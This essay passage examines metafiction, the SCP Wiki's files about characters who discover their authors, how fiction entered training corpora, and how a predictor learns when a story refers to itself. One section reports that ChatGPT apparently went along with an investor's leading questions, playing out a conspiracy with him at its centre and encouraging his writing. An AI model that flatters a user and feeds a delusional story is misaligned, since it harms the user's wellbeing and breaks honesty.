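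The files are written as if the reader worked for the Foundation. The notice on SCP-001 warns that the true file is among decoys and that an image in it will stop the heart of any unauthorised reader. *scp embeddings*, a collection of the files prepared for machine learning, includes a copy of this notice. SCP Wiki's *About the SCP Foundation* welcomes the visitor as a new recruit and wishes him luck. Then, under the heading "About Us", the wiki's members describe their writing project in their own voices, with only the heading to show that the text has left the fiction.

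Suppose that Hobday, whom a woman with a notebook once claimed to have written "last winter", worked for such an organisation. An invented file might read:

> Item #: H-12
>
> Object Class: Euclid
>
> Special Containment Procedures: Staff must keep H-12 in a locked drawer and not read beyond the current page.
>
> Description: H-12 is a short story by an unknown author. It begins, "Hobday put the kettle on and went to look for the cat." Caretaker Hobday (first name not on record) confirms that he did so at 07:40 on 3 May. The paper dates from the previous winter.
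>
> Addendum: When told what it said, Caretaker Hobday asked whether the cat comes back.

The claim is the same as Unamuno's in *Mist*, but nobody in the file argues about existence. The file contains two pieces of evidence, a time and the age of some paper, and a practical conclusion about a drawer. It has none of the phrases that would give away a fourth-wall break, such as "dear reader" or "I am a fictional character".

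### Staff who discover their authors

The science-fiction novelist S. Andrew Swann posted the best-known file of this kind on 15 September 2011. It is one of many rival proposals for what SCP-001 might be. In Swann's version, as TV Tropes summarises it, SCP-001 is the wiki's writers, who can rewrite the Foundation's reality whenever they like. The Foundation's staff try to keep this secret. In the story, they replace the script of *The Matrix*. Because a draft of Stephen King's novel came too close to the truth, they also cause the road accident that injured him in June 1999.

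The fullest treatment is SCP Wiki's *SCP-4410*, which presents three successive versions of one file. In the earliest, staff find a website where amateurs write about the "PAC Institute", an invented organisation that contains impossible things. The site's first story, about a statue that moves when nobody watches it, appeared on 4chan on 7 June 2007, two weeks before the real SCP-173. Many of the stories match objects the Foundation has locked up, and one matches an object that staff found only four days later. Staff test the writers for telepathy and hidden messages without result, and the writers believe they are making everything up.

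A similar case occurred in real life in 1944, when *Astounding Science Fiction* printed Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", which described a fission bomb more than a year before Hiroshima, and the FBI investigated. *Secured, Contained, Protected* (2021) connects the affair to the Foundation's suspicion of science and calls nuclear knowledge a state secret that someone could arrive at without stealing any documents. Cartmill had physics to work from, but the amateurs of the PAC site have no such source, so the staff look for a stranger cause.

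Ten years later, in the second version, the staff have found that 61% of the successful stories match a known object, 15% match one from another universe, 9% match one that staff discovered afterwards, and 15% match nothing. A researcher named Latisha Benson concludes that the site is "almost certainly a description of our authors by our authors". She recalls that when Swann first worked out the truth, the Foundation's leaders panicked and erased people's memories of it. Then they calmed down. Their experiences were as real to them as before, and they could hardly blame their authors when they too had made up stories in which people suffer. They set up a Department of Pataphysics to study their fictionality and what use it might be. The French writer Alfred Jarry coined the word "pataphysics" for a mock science of imaginary solutions.

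Benson gets a job after learning that she is fictional, the same news that kills Augusto. She stays calm, and her position is easier to defend than the Father's argument in Pirandello that characters are more real than people, because she claims only that her experiences matter to her. Her calm also reflects a change on the wiki. According to TV Tropes' *SCP Foundation / Tropes E to M*, early files show staff trying to kill the authors, and later ones show them coming to terms with their situation. Benson says her department kept the motto "Killing our Gods" because it sounds impressive.

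In the third version of the file, which is much darker, the amateurs have learned to stage their stories in the Foundation's world, using whoever happens to be there. A reader watching one opens a dead woman's purse, finds a picture of her children, and tells the author how well the detail works. He adds "Plus one," which is how members of the real wiki express approval. The dead recover when the story ends, but they remember it. Like Morrison's conversation with Animal Man, the scene is an accusation against the people who enjoy such fiction.

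In its containment procedures, the Foundation now advises staff caught in a story to think of it as fiction, because disbelief gives some protection. To watch the writers, it uses an artificial intelligence that has no interest in fiction and cannot suspend disbelief. Towards the end, two members of the PAC site discuss making their stories a permanent part of the world, changing the names, and forgetting that they wrote the stories, which implies that the Foundation's own world may have begun this way.

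### Fictionality with units

SCP Wiki's *ADMONITION* turns the same idea into physics, with fictionality as a quantity that researchers can measure. Its unit is the Daumal, presumably after René Daumal, a French writer who took up Jarry's pataphysics. Every universe has some number of "narrative dimensions", of which one is fictional and the rest are real. If there are *n* of them, the fictional share of the universe is 1/*n*:

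| Narrative dimensions | Fictional share | Who lives there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | "Flat" characters who can't decide anything for themselves |
| 2 | 50% | The Foundation |
| 3 | about 33% | Authors, in the simplest case |

An author's world can have more than three dimensions, but 1/*n* never reaches zero, so on this theory authors are always slightly fictional too. The file therefore counts everyone as a character, and a researcher in it named Placeholder McDoctorate expresses how fictional they are as a percentage. Borges similarly suggested that readers of *Don Quixote* might be fictitious.

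In the plot, McDoctorate wants to use the formula to bring back a dead director by writing him into a small artificial universe and then extracting him. The ruling council splits five to five, with two abstentions, and a larger body approves the plan 41 to 40. The tests go badly. An apple extracted from a simple story has so much importance attached to it that it disrupts work at the site. A colleague's dead dog returns as the standard brave dog of fiction, with none of its old habits. The dog's return is a good joke about writing, because a minimal description of a dog gives you only what most people would expect of one.

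Other files give the authors' power to something else. In the SCP Wiki's *Kate McTiriss's Proposal*, anything written in the first slot of the Foundation's database becomes true. Staff can't safely state facts in the report, so they present everything as opinion. Even the object class reads "Thaumiel (Subjective assessment)", where "Thaumiel" is the label for things the Foundation can use. Readers can work out the danger from the odd phrasing before anyone explains it.

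The SCP Wiki's *SCP-3812* is about Sam Howell, a dead man who rises from his grave and alters reality whenever it disagrees with what he perceives. The staff describe him as a patient and record paranoia, an inability to tell the real from the imagined, and voices that aren't there. An addendum is titled "Supersession and the Echelon of Reality", and fans usually interpret him as a character who has become aware of the story around him. On that reading, the staff misdiagnose him, because the voices do exist on a level of reality above his own.

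Writers have also turned the wiki's deletion process into fiction. Members delete entries that score badly, and Wikidot, which hosts the wiki, doesn't keep the history of a deleted page. According to Lost Media Wiki's *SCP-048 (partially found original versions of science-fiction story; 2008-2009)*, members deleted and rewrote the entry under that number so fast that most of the early versions are permanently lost. In SCP-3309, Foundation documents vanish, along with the things they describe, and staff find the wiki's ordinary deletion notice in their place. SCP-5356, according to TV Tropes, is a mausoleum where remnants of deleted entries turn up.

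These files complicate Semeijn's account of fourth-wall breaks. Benson's claim that her world has authors is true within her story, because the story includes them, whereas Hobday's "I am a fictional character" was false within his. Benson is also roughly right about the real authors. The history of the PAC site in SCP-4410, with its move to Wikidot in July 2008 and its numbered contests, is largely the history of the SCP wiki with the names changed. A model trained on SCP-4410 would learn a fairly accurate account of an online community, presented as a report on a supernatural threat.

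### SCP style in ChatGPT's answers

In July 2025 a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI posted screenshots of conversations with ChatGPT. He said he had used it to uncover a secret organisation that had harmed thousands of people. Wilkins, in Futurism's *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*, reported that observers quickly noticed how closely the answers resembled SCP files. Another Futurism article described the form as "strikingly similar".

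Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher whom Wilkins quotes, argued that a model trained on a lot of text in a particular style will answer in that style when given a similar prompt. The SCP wiki has more than 30 million words, about thirty times as many as the Harry Potter novels. In Howard's explanation, the investor happened to use words that resembled the wiki's, ChatGPT answered in the same style, and its answers encouraged him to write more of the same.

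This is a sound account of how a cue works, and it doesn't require the wiki to be a large part of the training text. The wiki can hardly be a large part, since its thirty million words are about one two-thousandth of the 61.5 billion in the 2017 copy of FanFiction.Net. But few other texts combine object classes, containment procedures and expunged data, so a handful of these terms could greatly narrow the likely continuations.

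Howard inferred that the wiki was in the training text but did not demonstrate it. Confic Magazine, which covers this kind of fiction, provides a little evidence. One of its writers had ChatGPT write about a dispute in the SCP community without using web browsing, and found only one error, a date that was off by a year. The model had evidently learned about the community from some text, but that text could have been news reports or forum posts rather than the wiki. The test also doesn't show that the model learned to write in the community's style.

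The evidence for the resemblance is people's impressions. In the forum post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, the writer recognised "SCP Foundation inspired AI slop" at a glance and admits to not having read all the screenshots. Experienced readers are often right about a style, but nobody seems to have systematically compared the wording with the wiki's, or with that of real incident reports and spy fiction, which also contain designations, sealed records and clearance levels.

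Even a perfect match wouldn't prove the style came from the wiki, because people copy and parody the wiki elsewhere. *SCP 3812*, a post on a gaming community's forum, reproduces the file on Sam Howell with minor wording changes. *My infohazards small working group Signal chat may have*, a joke on the forum LessWrong, includes "Leaks from SCP-4461" in a list of supposed secrets.

Agreeableness may explain why ChatGPT kept going. Some people who responded to the investor thought it had answered leading questions by playing out a conspiracy with him at its centre, and OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of ChatGPT for being too agreeable. An agreeable model could continue a user's dark story in any style it had learned, so Howard's explanation of the style may also be correct.

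In the screenshots, observers recognised the language of containment, which nearly every SCP file uses. Few SCP files are about authors, and the case gives no reason to think those files had any influence. Somebody could test Howard's claim by giving a model the same questions with and without a few of the wiki's typical words, then counting how many answers turn into case files. To find out whether the wiki was responsible, they would also need a model trained on the same text without the wiki or its copies.

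## How this fiction entered training corpora, 2015 to 2026

For most chatbots, nobody outside the company can check whether the training text included the SCP wiki or any other fiction. A few older models are easier to study because their developers named the corpus and other researchers later examined it.

### BookCorpus

In 2015 researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT published BookCorpus. They wanted a program that could match dialogue from film subtitles with sentences in the corresponding book. To train it, they downloaded free books from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks. They took only books of at least 20,000 words and reported 11,038 books, or about 985 million words.

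In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) found at most 7,185 different books among the files. The rest were copies, often of the same book in several genre folders. Romance accounted for 26% of the files and fantasy for 14%, while a separate vampire folder held 600 books. Ninety-eight files were empty, including one called "Song-of-Susannah". Stephen King wrote a novel with that title in which the heroes meet King himself, though the file may have been meant for a different book.

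Nobody seems to have looked for metafiction in BookCorpus, but Bandy and Vincent counted one kind of reader address while listing errors in the corpus. A sentence that begins "if you're reading this book and did not purchase it" and sends the reader back to Smashwords for a copy occurs 788 times. Another 70 sentences thank the reader for respecting the author's work. In these notices, as in a fan writer's notes, a real author speaks to real readers. One Smashwords author who heard about the corpus said "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". The notices are in the corpus because many files still had their copyright pages. A model trained on BookCorpus could learn from them that a voice talking about buying the book often comes just before or after a story.

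OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus in 2018. Later that year Google used it, together with the English Wikipedia, to train BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. According to Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), the Google engineer Jacob Devlin started work on BERT after seeing GPT's results and kept the same dataset. Bandy and Vincent report that BookCorpus or datasets derived from it were also used to train RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, three models that soon followed. A larger remake of BookCorpus from 2020, with 17,868 books, became part of the Pile, a public collection of training text.

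### Web crawls and Books3

As models grew, developers needed far more text than Smashwords could supply, and most of it came from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Its collection may include any page its crawler can open, including fan fiction, role-play threads, trope wikis and SCP files. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that AO3 blocked the crawler in December 2022. Common Crawl datasets already contained some fan fiction by then, and the block doesn't guarantee that later stories stay out.

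The same researchers write that the training text of most models includes books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and web pages that discuss those books. Most models have therefore probably been trained on both Don Quixote's conversation with Samson Carrasco and many essays about it.

The novels of Barth, Fowles and Calvino are still in copyright, so a full copy is more likely to reach a model through a collection like Books3, which contains about 170,000 books. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's investigation in *The Atlantic*, which found that Meta had used these books to train its LLaMA model and that about a third were fiction. That is roughly 57,000 books, about eight times as many as BookCorpus has. Books3 includes work by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith.

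### The AO3 scrape and Harvard's old books

In spring 2025 someone using the name nyuuzyou posted the text of about 12.6 million AO3 works on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. According to the *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, the collection covers the publicly accessible works with ID numbers from 1 to 63,200,000, which leaves out works that writers had restricted to logged-in users.

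According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, PaperDemon, an art and writing site that nyuuzyou had also scraped, broke the news on 15 April. By 23 April, copyright complaints had closed off access to the dataset on Hugging Face. The uploader then posted copies on ModelScope, a site based in China, and on a personal website based in Russia. ModelScope removed the dataset within hours, but it stayed up on the personal website.

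No developer is publicly known to have trained a model on this scrape. The Hugging Face page showed 2,244 downloads in a month, but a download doesn't necessarily lead to training, and people with copies don't have to disclose how they use them.

The dataset card lists separate fields for details such as the title, tags and characters, and one called "text" for the main content of the work. There is no field for the author's notes, so they are either mixed into the text or missing. The tags do come with each story. If a developer placed them before the text, a tag for fourth-wall breaking would become a strong cue for what follows.

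Harvard's collection, by contrast, was released with the library's cooperation. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 983,004 volumes that they identified as public domain, with about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Google scanned them in a project that began in 2006. About 60% of the wider collection dates from 1820 to 1920, the century of Thackeray, Brontë and Trollope. More than a third dates from 1880 to 1910, when novelists were already using the word "reader" less, according to Claridge's figures.

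The books Harvard published for others to train on include fiction mixed in with law, philosophy, science and other subjects. Their text comes from optical character recognition, in which a program reads letters off an image of the page, so devices like the black page in Sterne's *Tristram Shandy* don't survive. Users have to accept a non-commercial licence to download the books. Because other developers do the training, the public will learn which models use the books only if those developers say so.

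### How much of the web is fiction

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted the pages of a cleaned 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The "creative writing" format, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the corpus.

They got this figure by having a large language model label a sample of pages, then training a much smaller model to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was confident about the format, the smaller model's labels matched about 92% of the time. In the worst category, they matched about 80% of the time. Errors like these matter for a category as small as creative writing. Personal blogs made up 23% of the corpus, so if the smaller model misclassified one blog in fifty as a story, that alone would add almost half a percentage point to creative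 writing's share.

Developers rarely train on everything they have collected. They usually score each page with a quality filter and keep the best. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, rates how educational a page is. Another, DCLM-fasttext, looks for pages that resemble a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of pages that would help a model most on two question-answering tests. These choices change the share of fiction a great deal:

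| Kind of page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Tuned to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Literature as a topic | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Games as a topic | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

DCLM-fasttext almost triples the share of creative writing, perhaps because people often ask chatbots for stories. But each filter kept only 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so the amount of creative writing still fell, from about 3.8 billion tokens to 1.6 billion under DCLM-fasttext and to 0.4 billion under FineWeb-Edu.

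The literature row mainly covers writing about books, such as literary criticism. FineWeb-Edu raises the share of this writing and lowers the share of creative writing. A filter of this kind probably favours descriptions of fourth-wall breaks over the breaks themselves, since an essay on *Mist* looks more educational than a chapter of it. Nobody has tested this, because none of the labels concerns metafiction.

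Metafiction also occurs in formats other than creative writing. A role-play thread would probably be classified as a forum, and a film script as a transcript. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that one model-based filter removed 24.8% of documents overall, but a much higher proportion of those about games or from online communities. The filter rejected documents mainly for bad form, such as garbled text or broken sentences. Forum role-play and text-adventure transcripts consist largely of fragments, so it probably removed many of them.

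The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, which allows a second estimate. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's training data contains about 3.89 billion documents, of which 33 million (0.85%) are labelled "Literature". This percentage isn't comparable with the 1.9% for creative writing because it counts documents instead of tokens and the label includes non-fiction.

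Hamilton and Mimno also found 78,958 stories in the data used to tune OLMo 3 as an assistant. Three quarters came from collections based on real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and many were fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons. A model can therefore pick up the habits of fan fiction during both pretraining and assistant tuning.

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, write that researchers have done almost no systematic study of how much narrative pretraining corpora contain. They rated about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, for eleven qualities, such as conflict and how far a passage keeps to one character's perspective. Reddit and Project Gutenberg scored high on both. Self-reference isn't one of the eleven qualities. They also deliberately sampled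 extra narrative, so their results don't show what share of Dolma is narrative. They found that pages of creative writing differ from one another about as much as pages in the whole sample do, so two corpora with the same share of creative writing could contain quite different amounts of metafiction.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens with labels copied from Wettig and colleagues' formats, so anyone with enough computing power could use it to count creative writing on a larger scale.

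### What the developers of closed models don't disclose

Roland and So call it "notoriously difficult" to find out what is in a model's training data. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish a list of training documents or disclose what share of the text is fiction, which filters they applied, or whether they kept author's notes. Meta lets people download its Llama 3 models, but according to Wettig and colleagues, its report on them only briefly mentions cutting back "over-represented" kinds of data.

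Outsiders can infer a little about what a private corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues cite work by Hayase and others, who recovered the proportions of a private corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. Those rules depend on which letter combinations were common in the corpus. The method can work for estimating the share of a language, but hardly for metafiction, because "I am a fictional character" uses the same common letter combinations as other English text. A tester could also give a model the start of an obscure story and see whether it continues word for word. A match would show that the model had learned from some copy of the story, but not which site the copy came from. A model that fails the test may still have been trained on the story.

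### What cleaning does to a story

Before training, developers clean the text they have collected, and each kind of cleaning affects metafiction differently. Suppose that somebody has saved this invented page of fan fiction:

> Home / Log in / 412 comments
>
> Hobday's Kitchen, Chapter 9
>
> Disclaimer: I don't own Hobday.
>
> \* \* \*
>
> Somebody knocked a third time. Hobday stayed on the table.
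>
> A/N: Hobday, get down and answer it.
>
> "Answer it yourself," said Hobday. "You're the one who keeps writing knocks."

Boilerplate removal, which usually comes early, deletes text that belongs to the website or publisher, here the menu at the top of the page. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) lists what a program removed from 150 books from Project Gutenberg and BookCorpus: front and back matter, Gutenberg's own notices, illustration markers with their captions, and decorative separators. A program like this would also delete the row of asterisks on Hobday's page, which is the only sign that the disclaimer has ended and the story has begun.

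Rules like these would also remove most of the notices in BookCorpus addressed to readers who hadn't paid for the book. But in some novels, the front matter is part of the fiction. A program that treated a prologue as front matter would delete the quarrel between Unamuno and his hero's friend in *Mist*.

A line filter checks each line separately and might, for instance, delete any without closing punctuation, since menus and buttons rarely have any. Hobday's page would lose only its chapter title, but other forms would lose more. In the text adventure about Hobday's kitchen, the filter would delete "> shut door" and keep "You shut it", so the player's commands would disappear and the narrator would seem to make all the decisions. The SCP file on H-12 would lose "Object Class: Euclid", one of the phrases by which readers recognise the form. A play that prints each speaker's name on a separate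 line would turn into one long speech. Wettig and colleagues mention other filters that use surface statistics of a page, such as word length and repetition.

Deduplication removes repeated documents or passages. If every chapter about Hobday opens with the same disclaimer, a program that compares whole documents will keep every copy of the disclaimer, while one that compares passages may keep only the first. The amount lost depends on the collection. Near-duplicates made up 0.6% of the passages from the 150 books, whereas about 35% of BookCorpus's files are extra copies.

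Removing duplicate passages is particularly risky for stories in which characters read about themselves. Such a story can quote pages of the original novel, which the corpus probably also contains. A program could delete the quotation as a duplicate and leave the character's reply. Hobday's "I did not. It was on already" would then appear without the claim about the kettle that it answers.

Some researchers also strip out the writer's own voice. Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, collected 5.8 million stories by 1.4 million writers from FanFiction.Net and "rigorously cleaned" them of author names, notes and disclaimers. They were testing whether a program can recognise writers by their style, so a signed note would have given away the answer. They built the corpus for that research, not for training chatbots, but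 it shows what thorough cleaning removes. After all four steps, Hobday's page would read:

> Somebody knocked a third time. Hobday stayed on the table.
>
> "Answer it yourself," said Hobday. "You're the one who keeps writing knocks."

Hobday now seems to be shouting at whoever is outside the door, and "writing knocks" looks like a slip. A model can no longer learn from the line that Hobday is answering an author. Deleting author names would do similar damage to stories in which the author is a character. Bischoff and colleagues also left out crossovers (stories that combine two or more fandoms), including any in which characters from different series meet and compare their authors.

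Hobday's lines pass every cleaning step because they look like ordinary dialogue. Cleaning is therefore likely to remove disclaimers and author's notes much more often than the lines of fiction-aware characters. When it removes the notes but keeps the stories, fictional claims of authorship also become more common relative to real ones.

### Estimating the share of metafiction

The easiest way to estimate how much metafiction a corpus contains is to search it for phrases such as "dear reader" and "fictional character". This misses stories that use none of the phrases, and the matches it does find are misleading. Essays about metafiction use its vocabulary heavily, so a student's paper on *Mist* may contain "fictional character" more often than the novel does. Reviews and trope wikis quote the famous lines, and each quotation counts as another case. Duplicates inflate the count further, and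 six of the books in BookCorpus appear five times each. A search of that corpus for "you're reading this book" would also return at least 788 copyright notices.

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort documents, can do better because it takes the surrounding text into account. Researchers can correct for its mistakes if they measure its precision, the proportion of flagged documents that are metafiction, and its recall, the proportion of all the metafiction that it flags.

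Here is an example in which every number is invented. Someone draws 10,000 fiction documents at random, and a classifier flags 100 of them. People read the 100 and find that 30% are right, which makes 30 true cases. Suppose they also know that the classifier catches 60% of all true cases. The 30 are then 60% of the total:

> true cases = 100 × 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 50

Fifty documents out of 10,000 is 0.5%. Counting all the flags would have given 1%, double the correct figure, and counting only the confirmed ones would have given 0.3%.

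Precision is easy to check by hand because someone only has to read the flagged documents. Recall is much harder to check because it depends on the cases the classifier missed. In the example, 20 true cases remain among the 9,900 unflagged documents, so a person who reads 500 of these at random should expect to find about one. If she finds none, she will conclude that the classifier misses nothing and that the share is 0.3%. If she finds two, she will estimate about 40 missed cases and a share of 0.7%. Since a single document changes the result that much, a trustworthy figure would require reading thousands.

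Researchers can reduce their reading by taking most of their sample from documents that a first, rough classifier scored highly, as Johnson and colleagues did for the passages they labelled by hand. To estimate a share for the whole corpus, they then have to weight each document to correct for this selection. Even so, labelling is slow. Johnson and colleagues labelled only about 400 passages and took several months to settle how to apply their categories. Annotators of metafiction would have to agree on how to classify cases like the invitation in *Adam Bede*, on which narratologists disagree.

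A classifier's precision also depends on how common its target is. Hamilton and Mimno tested a classifier for fiction in general on 400 texts, half of them fiction. It caught 98% of the fiction, and 75% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the non-fiction. If it made mistakes at the same rate on 10,000 web pages, only 2% of them fiction, it would correctly flag 196 of the 200 stories but also wrongly flag about 3,200 of the other 9,800 pages. Only about 6% of its flags would be right. It may do better in practice, because the non-fiction in the test came from a collection of contemporary books, which resemble novels more than shop pages do. Still, applying the test's 75% to the web could overstate the classifier's precision by a factor of ten. The risk is greater for metafiction, which is rarer than fiction as a whole.

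The 0.5% in the example is also a share of documents, but a predictor learns from tokens, and the two shares can differ widely. In a collection of 7.3 million PDF files from the web, 3% of the files held half of all the tokens, according to *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026). If the 50 metafictional documents averaged 2,000 words and the rest averaged 8,000 (again invented figures), the metafictional ones would hold only about 0.13% of the words. The fourth-wall breaks themselves would make up an even smaller share because this figure, like a count of AO3 tags, includes the whole of each story.

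## What a predictor learns about when a story will refer to itself

Suppose that 0.5% of the stories in a corpus refer to themselves, which was the result of the invented classifier example. Before the text provides any cues, a good predictor should give a story a 1 in 200 chance of being self-referring. Each cue then changes that chance. The change is easiest to calculate using odds, the ratio of self-referring stories to ordinary ones, which start at 1 to 199.

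Bayes' rule gives the effect of a cue:

> odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the cue's frequency in self-referring stories divided by its frequency in ordinary ones. Suppose the woman at Hobday's table is a novelist, and novelists appear as characters 8 times as often in self-referring stories as in ordinary ones. The odds become 8 to 199, a probability of about 4%. Then she says she is stuck on a chapter. If talk of chapters is 10 times as common in self-referring stories, the odds become 80 to 199, and the probability is about 29%. Both ratios are invented, like the 0.5%, but with ratios of this size, two fairly ordinary details make a rare kind of story much more likely.

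Training moves a predictor's probabilities towards the result of this sum, without the predictor doing the sum, because of how training scores them. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever came next. If an opening leads to self-reference 4% of the time, a predictor that assigns self-reference a probability of 4% has an average penalty of 0.168. One that assigns 0.5% averages 0.217, and one that assigns 30% averages 0.391. The true frequency gives the lowest average penalty. Real training scores the next piece of text, not the kind of story, so a predictor learns to tell kinds of story apart only as far as this helps it predict the next words.

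The 29% is probably too high, because characters who are novelists also talk about chapters in ordinary stories. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if stories with a novelist mention chapters no more often than other stories of the same kind. The table shows the results for 20,000 hypothetical stories, both when this condition holds and when it doesn't.

| Stories | Self-referring | Ordinary | Share self-referring |
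|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| With a novelist | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| With a novelist and talk of chapters, if the cues are unrelated | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| With a novelist and talk of chapters, if novelists talk about chapters more | 18 | 149 | 11% |

In the last row, chapters come up in 15% of ordinary stories that have a novelist, but in only 3% of ordinary stories overall. For self-referring stories, the figures are 45% and 30%. Once a novelist has appeared, a mention of chapters is therefore only 3 times as common in self-referring stories as in ordinary ones, instead of 10 times, and it raises the probability that the story will refer to itself from 4% to 11%. If every story with a novelist mentioned chapters, the probability would stay at 4%.

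Some cues are also stronger evidence in combination than they would seem from their separate strengths. A detective story in which someone telephones for a man named Paul Auster is probably an ordinary detective story, and most books with Auster's name on the title page have no character called Auster. When the name appears both on the title page and in the story, as in *City of Glass*, the story very likely contains an author figure. A predictor can learn such combinations because it uses all the preceding text at once, whereas a person multiplying ratios from a list would miss them.

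### One break makes another likely

Suppose again that 1 story in 200 contains fourth-wall breaks, and that such a story has them in 20 of its 1,000 passages. If all stories are the same length, the rate over every passage in the corpus is

> 1/200 × 20/1,000 = 1/10,000

In a story that breaks the fourth wall, 20 passages in 1,000 do so. One break is strong evidence of being in such a story, so after it a predictor should give the next passage a 2% chance of containing another. That is about 200 times the chance for a passage picked at random from the corpus, but after Trollope's promise about Eleanor, the best guess is still that the plot resumes.

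The 2% figure holds only if the breaks are spread evenly through the story, and many come in clusters. The conversation between Unamuno and Augusto runs for pages. If the 20 breaks formed two conversations of ten passages each, 18 of them (90%) would be followed immediately by another break. Only two of the other 980 passages would lead into a conversation. A predictor can learn both patterns, Deadpool's scattered asides and Augusto's one long scene, and the wording of the first break will often show which pattern applies.

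A lack of breaks is also evidence. If breaks are scattered evenly, a story of this kind has a 13% chance of having none in its first 100 passages (0.98^100). A hundred passages without a break are therefore a cue with a ratio of 0.13, which lowers the odds from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 1,500. But *Mist* has thirty chapters without a break before Augusto takes the train to Salamanca, and Buddy Baker doesn't see his readers until issue 19. A predictor trained on many books like these should give a lack of breaks much less weight.

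When a language model writes a story, it predicts each new passage from the text it has already written. In the training text, a person chose to write each fourth-wall break, so a break is good evidence about the kind of story that person was writing. In a generated story, a break may appear by chance, but it raises the probability of further breaks just as much, because the model calculates from the text alone. A small error in the chance of a break per passage can also cause a large error in the share of stories that contain one. Suppose a model wrongly gives every passage of an ordinary story a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break. Over 1,000 passages, the chance of at least one is 63%, and more are then likely to follow.

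All of this requires the earlier break to be in the text the model can still use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could take only a limited stretch of text at a time. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, nevertheless report that people writing long stories with GPT-3 found them surprisingly easy to keep consistent, because a passage often implies the main events that led up to it. The writers also chose among several continuations, which must have helped. Later passages will probably imply that a character has discovered he is fictional, but they may not imply a single "dear reader" from four chapters earlier.

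### What follows a break

The training text contains patterns in how often breaks occur, who makes them, in what tone, how the characters know what they know, and what happens as a result. The speaker is usually the narrator in a Victorian novel, the hero in a superhero comic, and often the writer, in a note, in fan fiction. The characters' sources of knowledge also vary. Don Quixote hears about his book from a graduate, Augusto hears the truth from his author, and Little Nemo can see the lines of his panel. The staff of the SCP Foundation compare a website's stories with their own records, while Deadpool mostly doesn't explain how he knows.

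The results fall into a few recurring types.

| What follows | Example | How the text continues |
|---|---|---|
| A joke and a return to the plot | Deadpool asks for a montage | The action resumes, and the other characters carry on as normal |
| Dread | Buddy Baker sees his readers | Sombre talk about what it means to exist |
| Pleading with the author | Augusto begs to live | Dialogue, with one speaker in control of the other's fate |
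| Escape or revolt | Dermot Trellis's characters drug him | A plot in which the author is the victim |
| Resignation | Latisha Benson joins a department that studies her authors | Routine work, reports and grumbling |

One story can go through several of these, as *Mist* does.

Characters who have always known that they are fictional mostly joke, grumble or argue, as the customers of the Subreality Café do, while those who find out during the story usually suffer, at least at first. If this pattern holds beyond the famous examples, when a character finds out helps predict the reaction, and a predictor should give dread a higher probability after "I wrote you last winter" than after Hobday's complaint about his first name. Jokes are probably the most common result overall, as the TV Tropes editors say they are for medium awareness. But critics write far more about Augusto's despair than about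 any single gag, so a corpus with a lot of criticism may contain more dread than the fiction alone would.

Such descriptions may influence what a model writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A wiki entry stating that Hobday complains to his readers could similarly make a model more likely to write his complaints. However, the model in the experiment could already write German, and a model that has learned from few stories that break the fourth wall may write such breaks poorly.

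### Simulators, writers and role-players

The odds calculation does not specify what a network must represent to predict a story well. Several accounts try to answer this question, some focusing on the events behind the text and others on the writer or the character.

Reynolds and McDonell describe a language model as a generator of branching stories. If a program draws the next word at random several times from the same opening, it gets several continuations, each of which can branch again. They distinguish uncertainty about the future, such as whether the hero will escape, from uncertainty about the present, such as whether the mysterious mentor is good or evil, which is already settled in the story. The 4% and the 29% are of the second kind, because they are the chance that the woman at the table is already Hobday's author before the text has made this clear. In one branch she admits to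 having written him, and in another she has come about the cat. The 1 in 50 is mainly uncertainty about the future, within a story whose kind is already clear.

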